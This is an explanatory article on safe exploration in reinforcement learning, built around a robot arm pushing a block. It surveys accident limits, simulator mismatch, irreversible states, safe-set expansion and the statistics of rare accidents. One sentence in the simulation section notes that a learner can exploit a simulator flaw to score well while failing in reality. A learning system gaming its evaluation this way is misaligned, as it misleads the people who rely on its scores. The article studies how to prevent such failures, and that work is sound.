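# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: limiting the probability of accidents and their number during training

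## Learning by trial and error, and what counts as an accident

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, gets better at a task by trying actions and repeating the ones that score well. It has produced superhuman players of Go and StarCraft, and engineers also use it to control robots. Safe exploration is the study of how a learner can find out what works without doing too much damage along the way. This is difficult because a learner that starts out knowing little about a task has to try actions to see what they do, and some of them cause damage.

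*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) includes a simulated task that is simple enough to use as an example throughout. A Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, has to push a block across a table to a goal. The block stands upright and is 5 cm wide, 5 cm deep and 10 cm tall. The attempt fails if the block topples.

At each time step the learner receives the *state*, a description of the situation, here roughly the positions of the arm and the block. It picks an *action*, here a velocity for the arm's hand. The world then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the learner receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing at the task. Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*,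 which training gradually changes. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until success, an accident or a time limit, which is 500 steps for the block task.

Most learners also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They multiply a reward by a *discount factor*, written γ and set to 0.99 in the block task, once for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% (0.99^100) of its full value, and one at the end of a 500-step episode counts for less than 1%.

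Suppose the arm has found that a slow push near the foot of the block gets the block to the goal. It can keep doing that, which is *exploitation*, or it can try a faster push higher up, which might be better or worse. Taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them is *exploration*. In a simple method called ε-greedy, the arm takes the best action it has found most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01, the arm makes about five random moves in a 500-step episode.

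How much harm a random move can do depends on mechanics that the learner doesn't know at the start. A push on a standing block makes it slide or tip first, depending on the height of the push and the friction underneath, as in the worked problem on Purdue University's *Tipping vs. slipping* page. The method in Engineering Statics' *Slipping vs. Tipping* is to calculate the force needed for each, and the smaller one determines what happens first. The block slides once the push exceeds the friction coefficient times its weight. It tips once the push times its height above the table exceeds the weight times half the block's width, which is 2.5 cm here. So a slow push at half height, 5 cm up, slides the block if the friction coefficient is below 0.5 and topples it if the coefficient is higher. For a push at 8 cm, that threshold falls to about 0.31.

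### A separate signal for harm

The obvious way to discourage toppling is to subtract points from the reward when it happens. Bharadhwaj and colleagues include a learner of this kind among their comparisons, with a penalty of 10 for each failure. If a faster push earns one extra point on average, the learner gains by it as long as it adds less than ten percentage points to the chance of toppling (ignoring the reward lost when the episode ends early). No designer chose this threshold, which follows from the size of the penalty relative to the extra reward.

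This is close to the first of two objections that Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise against a single reward. Designers cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too low, the learner behaves dangerously, and if it is too high, the learner may learn nothing. Their second objection is that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not constrain what happens during training.

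They recommend instead the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary model a *cost*, a second number that the learner receives at each step and that has nothing to do with the reward. The designers also set a limit d on the cost, and the problem becomes:

maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d

For the block, the cost is 1 at the step where it topples and 0 otherwise, and toppling ends the episode. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and its average over many episodes is the probability of an accident. The accident limit, written χ, caps that probability. The average can be read as a probability because Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not discount the cost. Other work, such as *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), discounts costs as well as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a block that topples at step 300 would then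 count for about a twentieth of one that topples immediately.

Ray and colleagues note that safety requirements tend to have a point past which improvement stops mattering. This is another reason to prefer a limit to a penalty, because a limit can be set at that point, while a penalty keeps pushing the learner towards more caution.

### Why simulation does not always remove the problem

The learner could topple simulated blocks instead of real ones. Most researchers train their learners in simulation, and it works surprisingly well. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and drones that beat human racing champions, all trained with the help of simulation. If the simulator is good, accidents during training waste only computer time.

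Even a small error in the simulator can cause an accident in the real world. If the simulated table has a friction coefficient of 0.45 and the real one 0.55, a learner that has settled on pushing at half height slides every simulated block to the goal but topples the real one on the first try. Such errors are common. Simulators simplify contact between objects to save computing time, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, and friction is hard to measure and changes over time. The learner can make matters worse by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, because a policy that scores well this way looks like any other good policy until it is tried outside the simulator.

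*PGDG* (2026) gives an example on hardware. A two-armed robot, trained on simulated data, handled cardboard objects in 40 real trials per task. The most common failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but real cardboard gave way at the surface and edges, which lowered the effective friction. Lower friction would not harm the upright block, because it makes sliding likelier than tipping, but if real friction were higher than simulated by the same amount, the block would fall over.

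A common remedy is to randomise the simulator, so that the learner practises on many values of friction. But as a safety measure this has a weakness, which As and colleagues point out: an average over simulated worlds can understate the risk in the real one. Suppose a given push slides the block on nine of ten simulated tables and topples it on the tenth. The average accident rate is 10%, but if the real table resembles the tenth, the real rate is 100%. Their method adds a penalty to the estimated risk of any action whose outcome differs a lot between the simulated versions, which steers the learner away from pushes that depend on the exact friction. It kept two real robots within their safety limits without any practice on hardware. The method's guarantee holds only if the mismatch between simulation and reality is bounded and the designers choose a penalty weight large enough to cover it.

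For some tasks, a good simulator may not exist. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating people would push training into the real world. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people still follow preset motion patterns and react in simple ways, so a learner can practise on them without learning much about how real people behave near a robot.

Much work on "safe reinforcement learning", however, concerns accidents caused by the finished policy rather than accidents during training. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for a policy that never causes an accident once training is over. They assume that training takes place in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains the damage, and they explicitly leave safe exploration out of scope. A learner can do well on accidents during training and badly on accidents afterwards, or the reverse. Suppose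 one training run topples 2,000 blocks and produces a policy that topples one block per 1,000 pushes, while a second run topples 100 blocks and produces a policy that topples one per 100. If training is simulated, the first run is better. If the blocks are real, the first run has caused fewer accidents in total only after about 211,000 further pushes. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both whether the final policy keeps within its limit and the average cost over the whole of training.

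### What counts as an accident

All of these counts depend on how an accident is defined. In the technical literature, an accident is an event that the designers have marked as unacceptable and that ends or damages the attempt. Many papers call it a failure or a violation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write it as a function that assigns 1 to every failure state and 0 to every other state.

Even for the block, marking accidents takes some care. A block of these proportions passes its balance point at a tilt of about 27 degrees. If the designers mark it as toppled at 45 degrees, then at 30 degrees it is falling but the cost is still 0. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the *safe set*, the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the *feasible set*, the states from which a given policy will continue to satisfy it. At 30 degrees,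 the block is in the safe set but outside the feasible set for most policies, though not for one that has learned to catch the block with the arm. The recorded accident therefore often comes later than the mistake behind it, and the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the accident.

### The 2020 exchange

A deeper doubt is whether "accident" is a usable concept. Evan Hubinger's *Exploring Safe Exploration* (2020) opened a thread on this question on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Hubinger criticised the common description of safe exploration as the learner not making an "accidental mistake", and asked from whose point of view a mistake is accidental. If an accident is any failure that an engineer outside the system did not intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is a failure that the trained model itself did not intend, the term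 only makes sense for a model with intentions, and for such a model avoiding accidents would just be a matter of competence. If it is whatever the training objective scores very badly, every failure to cope with a new situation qualifies, and safe exploration is another name for generalisation.

Hubinger proposed to define the field as "improving across-episode exploration" instead, using a distinction from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. *Within-episode* exploration helps before the attempt is over. If the friction of the table differs from one episode to the next, the arm benefits from nudging the block gently first to find out how it moves. Ordinary training rewards this, because the nudge leads to a better push a few seconds later. *Across-episode* exploration helps only in later attempts. When the training algorithm randomly varies the height of the push to find out which heights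 work, the variation doesn't help with the current block and may well knock it over. Designers have to add that kind of exploration deliberately, and it can conflict with earning reward in the current episode. According to Hubinger, research on safe exploration tries to reduce this conflict, which is worst when a system learns in the real world and might crash an actual car to get more data about car crashes.

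Shah replied that machine learning already used the criticised description, and that giving an established term a second meaning would cause confusion. He agreed that the description made little sense for very powerful AI systems, because it depends on an engineer who judges from outside, but he thought it made a lot of sense for current systems. For example, engineers who want to train a self-driving car without a single collision can use what they know about collisions to guide the training. He then asked for an example of better across-episode exploration that would not count as preventing an accidental mistake, or the reverse. Hubinger declined because he doubted that "preventing an accidental mistake" had a definite meaning.

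Shah seems to have the stronger argument, at least for present purposes. Hubinger objected that, from the engineer's point of view, every unintended failure counts as an accident. But if the engineer marks particular events as accidents before training begins, only those events count, and everyone can agree on whether one has occurred. However, this definition depends on the engineer choosing the right events.

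Alex Ray, who posted in the thread as Aray and had worked on the benchmark in the 2019 paper, made two predictions that he said he held weakly. The first was that episodes would probably become obsolete, since people learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration would then merge. The second was that the sharp boundary between accidents and non-accidents would give way to a smooth range from wanted to unwanted behavior. For example, a robot arm hitting the table is an accident, but engineers would also like to avoid a motion that wears out a joint faster than some alternative, even though it isn't an accident. Hubinger partly agreed about episodes but kept the distinction between the two kinds of exploration, because training rewards only some exploration, with or without episode boundaries.

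The record since then is mixed on the second prediction. Wagner and colleagues (2025) still deliberately rule out any catastrophic failure. In their view, no amount is acceptable, so a positive limit misdescribes the goal. Robotics has moved the other way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts damage to objects, broken preconditions and states from which the robot can no longer recover the task as safety failures, even when nothing has yet collided.

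Another commenter in the thread suggested dropping the notion altogether, treating training as one long sequence of episodes, and measuring *regret*, the total shortfall against the best policy the learner could have followed from the start. If one catastrophe outweighs everything else in that total, a learner with low regret has to be safe, and safe exploration is just good learning when some mistakes are catastrophic. This seems right where accidents really are that bad. But it puts accidents and rewards back on a single scale, so somebody must again decide how many points a toppled block is worth, a decision the separate cost was meant to avoid.

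### A crash, a worn joint and a broken vase

The definitions can disagree even about a simple crash. Suppose the arm swings into the table. Any sensible designer would have marked that event, so it counts as an accident under the definition that relies on the designer's markings. It also adds to regret if the reward reflects the damage. Under Hubinger's definition, the answer depends on the cause. If the arm hit the table because the training algorithm inserted a random move, exploration caused the crash. If a half-trained policy wrongly rated that action as the best available, no across-episode exploration was involved, though the damage is the same. This looks like the example that Shah asked for, and it counts against the proposed definition, because a learner early in training often misjudges which action is best.

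The marked-event definition is harder to apply to joint wear, because there is no event to mark, but designers can create one. In another task from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, a simulated robot has a health counter that starts at 25 and drops by one for each step it spends in a trap, and the accident occurs when the counter reaches zero. A counter for joint wear could work the same way, or the designers could treat wear as what Wagner and colleagues call a soft constraint, a cost that is tolerable while its average stays low. Neither approach helps if the count resets every episode. If a joint can withstand a million units of wear, a limit of five units per episode allows both a way of pushing that uses one unit per episode and a way that uses three, but the first destroys the joint after a million episodes and the second after about 333,000. Alex Ray's doubts about episode boundaries therefore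 matter in practice here. Simulation is little help either, since Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators typically leave out wear.

The definition works least well for harm that nobody marked as a cost. Safety Gym, a benchmark built by Ray and colleagues, contains an example by design. Its simulated robots move through cluttered spaces that include vases, small blocks that represent fragile objects. Touching a vase incurs a cost in the harder version of one navigation task but not in the easier version, which has only one vase. A robot in the easier version can therefore knock the vase over in every episode and finish with a perfect safety record. Regret includes this harm only if the reward does, and Hubinger's definition has a similar limitation because it measures exploration against the reward and its constraints. Only the engineer's broad sense of an unintended failure covers the harm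 regardless. Kim and colleagues take a similarly broad view, listing omitted constraints among the hazards that a safety assessment should cover.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written costs will miss things. They answer that an agent can learn its cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward function. They add that a rule such as not striking a person should carry over between tasks, while a reward for assembling widgets would not. This helps with harms that someone has judged in at least one task, but breaking a vase that no one has thought about still won't be counted as an accident.

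## Why it is hard to explore without accidents

Even if the designers mark exactly the right events as accidents, a learner can rarely avoid all of them during training. There are several reasons for this, and they rest on different assumptions, so a method that deals with one may not deal with the others.

### When the only signal is the accident itself

Suppose the robot arm learns about toppling only from the cost signal. Until the first block falls, every cost in its records is 0, just as it would be if the block could not fall, so the arm has no reason to prefer a low push to a high one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a learner with only this signal, training only on its own attempts, has to fail a few times. An arm might get lucky or never push, but no method can guarantee that an arm that learns to push this way will never topple a block.

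Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the extreme case, called the "Heaven or Hell problem". One of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. The learner has no way to tell them apart in advance, so it can only guess.

A learner may need only a small number of accidents, though. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner that keeps trying a set of actions and permanently drops any action that causes an accident. An action with accident probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average and causes exactly one accident. If six of twenty possible pushes can topple the block, the learner topples it six times in all.

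This simple rule only works if the designers want a final policy that never has accidents. If they tolerate some, one toppled block is little evidence against a push, and the learner has to estimate how often each push fails. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test for this. Suppose the arm should reject pushes that topple the block more than 10% of the time and keep those that topple it less than 5% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good push. By their bound, the arm may need about 146 tries on average to reject a push that fails just over 10% of the time, which means about 15 toppled blocks for that push alone. In tasks with several steps, the bound also grows with the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it causes.

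The best reply to this argument is to drop one of its premises and give the learner information from another source. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that their learner's data store can start with records of earlier attempts, so the learner can use accidents that have already happened. Demonstrations are another source. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), the learner is not allowed to explore. It works out from recorded runs what each action might require and what it does, then plans with only those actions. It therefore never discovers an action that nobody demonstrated.

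A person can also supply the missing knowledge directly. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) imagine a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs. Between episodes, its owner labels actions as safe or unsafe in situations the robot has already seen. The robot starts with a policy known to be safe, such as standing still, and adds only actions that are safe under every candidate rule consistent with the labels so far. Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action in training, provided that the true rule is among the candidates and the labels are correct.

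### Mistakes that the learner cannot undo

Standard theory does offer guarantees for learners that explore freely, but these cover how well the learner eventually does, and they assume that it can make up for its early mistakes. The usual form of this assumption is *ergodicity*: from every state, some policy leads to every other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems break before a learner has explored much of anything, so the assumption fails for them. A robot helicopter cannot get from "crashed" back to "hovering" by any choice of actions. (Terminology varies. Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, call the general case "communicating" and treat ergodicity as an additional assumption.)

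Liaw and Plaut add that theorists who don't assume ergodicity usually assume a reset at the start of each episode instead. This is reasonable for the block, which somebody can stand up again, but a crashed helicopter has to be replaced. Without either assumption, the guarantees no longer hold, and there are proofs that an agent that explores such a world thoroughly enough is bound to meet with disaster.

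An earlier workshop version by Moldovan and Abbeel gives three definitions of safety for different uses. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble should always be able to get back to where it started. A learner that experiments with a chemical plant's settings should keep the plant's expected earnings above a minimum. A helicopter should stay within limits on tilt, speed and position that experienced pilots have set, so that it would land safely if the controls shut down. Mathematically, all three require a single policy to maximise one expected sum, for exploration, while keeping another, for safety, above a limit.

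The 2012 paper concentrates on getting back. The learner leaves a home state and somebody recalls it at a random time. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if

probability of getting home from wherever the recall finds it, using one return policy ≥ δ

At δ = 0.9, the learner may be unable to return up to one time in ten when it is recalled. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

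Some simpler definitions fail. It isn't enough to require that a way home exists in each possible world, because the learner may not know which way that is. If one of two paths back is a trap and the learner doesn't know which, it has only an even chance of getting home. Averaging over the possible worlds first also fails. Suppose a ramp is equally likely to be climbable or too steep. In the averaged world, each attempt to climb it succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed (99.9%). In the real world, if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine.

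Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The proof uses a well-known logic puzzle, which is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can hold together when each needs at least one of three statements to hold. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the puzzle into a map on which the learner can get home only if every condition holds, so finding out whether the learner has any chance of getting home amounts to solving the puzzle. With 30 statements there are more than a billion combinations of true and false, and each further statement doubles the number. The difficulty comes from not knowing the transition probabilities, since standard methods solve the problem efficiently when they are known.

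They instead check a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They average the possible worlds, but subtract a penalty for every action whose outcome differs between them. As and colleagues later did something similar with simulators. The penalty is large enough that the result never exceeds the true chance of getting home, so every policy that passes is safe, though some safe policies fail. In one of their examples, the true risk of being stranded was 20%, and the method estimated it at about 40%.

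They tested the method on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The explorer can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. They compared the method with a version of R-max, a standard exploration algorithm that treats whatever it has not tried enough as highly rewarding. In the examples, the R-max explorer steps down towards unseen squares and gets trapped among higher ones before it has seen the whole map. The safe explorer explores elsewhere first and drops down only if it has found a way back up.

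The safe explorer uncovered more than the ordinary one on randomly generated maps. It also did so in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where the rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in the height map. The ordinary explorer scored 3,214 before it got stuck in a crater. The safe one scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70.

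So some caution was worthwhile here, but more caution still meant less exploration, and no real mission would accept a 30% chance of losing the rover. The result also depends on having no resets, because an explorer that somebody lifted out of the crater after each fall would lose much less.

Defining safety as the ability to return to the starting state can also prevent damage that the designer didn't think to penalize, such as a broken vase. If the starting state includes an intact vase, a robot that breaks it can never return to that state, so the constraint forbids breaking it. But the constraint would also forbid using up a tube of glue. And if the state describes only the robot's position, the constraint allows the robot to break the vase, because the robot can still return to where it started.

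### Judging places the learner has not been

To hold back from a cliff, the learner has to know something about the squares beyond it before going there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, point out that without any prior knowledge this is impossible. They assume that similar states are about equally safe, which they think holds for many practical problems. More precisely, they assume a known limit L, the *Lipschitz constant*, on how fast the measured safety of a state can change with distance. An unvisited state then counts as safe if

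safety measured at a visited state − L × distance > safety threshold

(with an allowance for measurement error). The learner must also be able to reach the state and return from it through states it already considers safe. Checking this separately takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method. Many later safe-set methods expand cautiously in the same way.

A natural measure of the block's safety margin is the friction coefficient at which a push would tip it, minus the actual coefficient. If the table's coefficient is 0.45, a push at 5 cm has a margin of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. Above that height, the margin shrinks by at most 0.1 per centimetre. After a single measurement at 5 cm, the arm can therefore treat pushes up to 5.5 cm as safe without trying them. The true limit is about 5.56 cm, so the rule works well here.

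Now suppose that part of the table has a thin rubber mat on it with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The arm pushes the block towards the mat at a height of 5 cm, and its designers have assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.02 per centimetre along the table. After every successful push, the rule clears the next 2.5 cm. At the edge of the mat, the margin drops discontinuously from 0.05 to −0.3, and the block topples on a spot that the rule had cleared. The mat is a hidden cliff that could not be predicted from the earlier successes, and no finite L would have been correct for this table.

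Choosing a very large L doesn't solve the problem, because the arm then clears almost nothing. Looking ahead is better where the task allows it. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover measures heights at a distance, so it can detect a cliff in its line of sight. But a camera may not reveal friction, and the arm would need some way to test the mat without risking the block.

Even when the smoothness assumption is true, it may not help in situations far from familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can either act or abstain in each round. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Suppose there are 100 rounds, every situation lies at distance 100 from anything familiar, and rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Smoothness and good results in familiar situations are then consistent with acting earning 1 every time, but also with it losing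 99 every time. If the two are equally likely, a learner that never acts has an average regret (shortfall from the best possible total) of 50, and a learner that acts even once has an average regret of at least 49.5. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can make its regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds in situations like this. Their own algorithm learns only near familiar situations and abstains elsewhere.

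The kind of feedback matters too. Bennett and colleagues compare numerical readings of safety with labels such as "accident" or "no accident". If the arm has learned only that a push at 3 cm was safe and one at 9 cm toppled the block, the boundary could lie anywhere in between. Readings of the safety margin at a few safe heights would show it shrinking, and the arm could estimate where it reaches zero. In their illustration, the readings leave much less uncertainty than the labels, even though only the readings contain noise. A learner that receives only labels therefore has trouble judging new states as well as old ones.

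### Data from the safe region only

A cautious learner collects data only where its model of the world already predicts that it will be safe, and that model depends on the data it has collected. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, analyse how far a learner can get under these conditions. Their *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the learner can stay safe indefinitely, even in the worst case the current model allows.

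Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data throughout that zone, then remove from the model every prediction that conflicts with the data or with the smoothness assumption.

As the set of possible outcomes shrinks, more actions become provably safe, so the zone can grow and provide new data. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The process stops at an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and more data from the zone can't improve the model. They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it, which is why such methods need some form of smoothness.

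The proof doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium includes everything that is actually safe. In three simulated tasks the method caused no accidents, but it didn't always find the whole of the true safe zone. It found the whole zone in 8 rounds for an object that speeds up and slows down along a line, but only 96% for a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, and it stopped at 52% for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the pendulum result. Safe exploration may be unable to reach the rest, or their algorithm may have missed some of it because it uses an approximation for the second step, which is again NP-hard to solve exactly.

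The results also depend heavily on what the learner knows at the start. In the task with the moving object, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The learner still found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but found only about 1% of it with 2.00, which is 16% too high. The share it found also fell from 100% to 0.44% when Yang and colleagues halved the radius of the area around the resting point in which the learner knew the exact dynamics from the start, from 2 to 1.

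They recommend starting with a constant that is too high and lowering it until the learner gets somewhere useful, but never below the true value. This is hard to do when nobody knows that value. A learner stuck at 1% looks the same whether the constant is too high or the world outside really is dangerous. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from existing data, but data from only the safe zone may miss steeper changes outside it. The best remedy is more prior data or a more accurate physical model, either of which makes the first zone larger. The same remedy applies to a learner that has only accidents to learn from.

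### Accidents that are too rare to learn from

More data would help with the problems described so far, but when accidents are rare, even a large amount of data can contain almost no information about the danger. By Castellano and colleagues' formula, it takes 1,000 tries on average to detect an action that causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, and a million to detect one that does so once in a million. Even after 1,000 pushes that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a block fall, there is a 37% chance that no block has fallen. The arm's records would then look the same as if the push were perfectly safe, and the first accident would come after training, when people may have stopped watching.

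Researchers may have had little practice with this problem. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, went through 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022 and catalogued 178 risk factors, meaning dangers or undesirable features of the task that the learner should avoid or mitigate. They then sorted these by how often the bad outcome follows when the learner is in a position to trigger it:

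| Frequency | Probability | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 100% | 112 |
| Common | 50% to under 100% | 15 |
| Sporadic | 25% to under 50% | 3 |
| Uncommon | 10% to under 25% | 9 |
| Rare | 1% to under 10% | 4 |
| Very rare | under 1% | 0 |
| Could not be assigned | – | 35 |

The measure makes the empty row look somewhat worse than it is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues calculate the probability of harm for each combination of state and action that can lead to it, not for each episode. Falling into a hole in the floor counts as certain because a robot that steps into the hole always falls, even if it comes near the hole only once in a million episodes. The table therefore doesn't show that accidents were frequent in these experiments. Some of the 35 unassigned factors may also have been very rare, and the survey ends in 2022.

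Most of the catalogued dangers follow reliably from a particular action. These are the easiest kind to learn, since an agent can identify a hole by falling into it once. A push that topples the block once in 500 tries would belong in the empty row, and we can infer little from an agent's success with holes about how it would handle such a push. Many of the risks were also not severe, as 67 of the 178 had no real-world consequences, often because they came from grid worlds or games.

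Measuring near misses is a good way to deal with the problem of rare accidents. A push that topples the block once in 1,000 tries may tilt it to 20 degrees, close to its balance point, much more often. An arm that records the tilt can learn from these pushes without toppling the block. This works for dangers that build up gradually. If the block falls only when the arm's motor briefly jams, it may barely tilt on any ordinary push, and the arm can't learn about the jam from the tilt.

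## What a maximum accident probability means

Since a learner can rarely avoid every accident during training, its designers have to decide how many they will accept. Bharadhwaj and colleagues express that decision as a limit on each policy the learner uses:

expected number of accidents in an episode ≤ χ

The accident limit χ is at least 0 and less than 1, and is 0.03 in the main experiments. The expectation averages over everything that varies between episodes, such as the block's starting position and the random part of the policy. Meeting the limit therefore does not guarantee that any single episode will be free of accidents. A policy that topples the block in three of every hundred episodes still meets a limit of 0.03. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that its limit on average cost guarantees nothing about any single run.

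The expected number of accidents equals the probability of an accident only if the first accident ends the episode, as it does with the block. In Safety Gym, a robot can touch a vase and carry on. If it pushes a vase for 50 steps in one episode out of 100, and each step counts as one accident, the expected number of accidents per episode is 0.5, while the probability of an accident is 0.01.

The probability of an accident in an episode can't exceed the expected number of accidents. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) derive this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* from Boole's inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A limit on the expected number is therefore stricter than the same limit on the probability. But a limit of 1 or more on the expected number allows an accident in every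 episode.

Discounting the cost also means that a limit on it no longer guarantees the same limit on the accident probability, because later accidents count for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a correction that restores the guarantee. In the block example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the correction requires a limit of about 0.0002 on the discounted cost to keep the accident probability within 0.03. This is very conservative, as it rules out a policy that topples one block in 1,000 on the first push and never topples one later.

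### Per step, per episode and per training run

A 3% limit means little until the designers say whether it applies to each step or to a whole episode. If the arm had a 3% chance of toppling the block at every step, the block would stand for about 33 steps on average, and it would stay up for a full 500-step episode about once in four million attempts. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 3%, the risk at each step has to be about 0.006%. Wachi and colleagues think per-step limits are promising because they are easier to handle in theory and in practice, but designers who use them still need to do this conversion.

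Suppose the arm's accident probability stays exactly at the limit χ = 0.03 throughout training and the episodes are independent. The chance that at least one block falls in 100 episodes is then 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Over 1,000 episodes the expected number of accidents is 30, and the actual number will usually be between 20 and 40.

Designers who want at most a 5% chance of any accident in those 1,000 episodes have to divide the 5% among them, which leaves 0.00005 per episode. That is 600 times stricter than 0.03. (They could also lower the limit as training goes on, or set it to zero if they know enough in advance to make that possible.)

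Boole's inequality guarantees the 0.00005 figure even if the episodes are related. The 95% figure requires the episodes to be independent, which they may not be. Suppose 3% of tables are so rough that every push topples the block, the other 97% are safe, and the arm trains on one randomly chosen table without adapting. Before training, the chance of an accident in any given episode is 3%, and the expected total is still 30. But there is a 97% chance that the block never falls and a 3% chance that it falls in all 1,000 episodes. This arm and the previous one are equally safe by the standard of a per-episode limit.

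### The rule of three

To find out whether a policy meets its limit, the designers can run it and count accidents. If they see none, a rule from medicine gives the highest rate that is still plausible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without the event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

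maximum risk = 3/n (for n above 30)

The 3 comes from finding the accident rate that would produce n accident-free episodes only 5% of the time. For small rates, the chance of n accident-free episodes is roughly e^(−n × rate), which equals 0.05 when n × rate is about 3. So it takes about 100 accident-free episodes to show a rate below 3%, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million. If each push took a minute, the arm would have to push blocks continuously for nearly six years to complete three million episodes.

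| Accident rate per episode | Chance of an accident in 100 episodes | Chance of an accident in 1,000 episodes | Accident-free episodes needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 95% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.00005 | 0.5% | 5% | 60,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

As the third row shows, designers who plan a run of 1,000 episodes would first need 60,000 accident-free episodes, 60 times the length of the run, to show by testing alone that the run has less than a 5% chance of an accident. A single accident during testing raises the requirement. For a limit of 3% per episode, it rises from 100 episodes to about 157.

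The rule also assumes a constant accident rate, but training changes the policy. If the arm updates its policy every ten episodes, then after 100 clean episodes only the last ten came from the latest version. Ten clean episodes rule out only rates above about 26%. The earlier episodes are still useful if each update changes the policy very little, but then the designers are relying on the updates being small as well as on the count.

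A reasonable objection is that the rule ignores what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the count with prior information, and warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to a bad decision later. For example, suppose one way of pushing has toppled none of 100 blocks and another has toppled 15 of 1,000. Their upper bounds are 3% and about 2.3%. A planner who compares the bounds would choose the second push, which is known to topple blocks, though the first may well be safer.

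This is a good argument against using the bound to choose between actions. It is less convincing as an argument against using the bound to check whether a policy meets its limit, because the prior information about a robot often comes from a simulator, and the simulator may be wrong about friction in a way that causes accidents.

### The guarantee error

Clean episodes can be a matter of luck, and so can any other data that a learner relies on. Methods that promise to keep the accident rate under a limit therefore state a second probability. The guarantee error, written ω, is the probability that the learner's data mislead it and the promised limit does not hold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that their bound holds with probability at least 1 − ω. (The bound is χ plus some error terms, not χ itself.)

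The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities of something going wrong. With χ = 0.03 and ω = 0.05, the promise is that there is at least a 95% chance of ending up with a policy that topples no more than 3% of blocks. If the promise fails, nothing limits the accident rate, and in the worst case every block falls. The overall chance of an accident in an episode could then be as high as

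0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0785

or nearly 8%. Lowering χ to one in a million while leaving ω at 0.05 reduces this worst case only to about 5%. A very low accident limit is therefore worth little unless the guarantee error is very low too.

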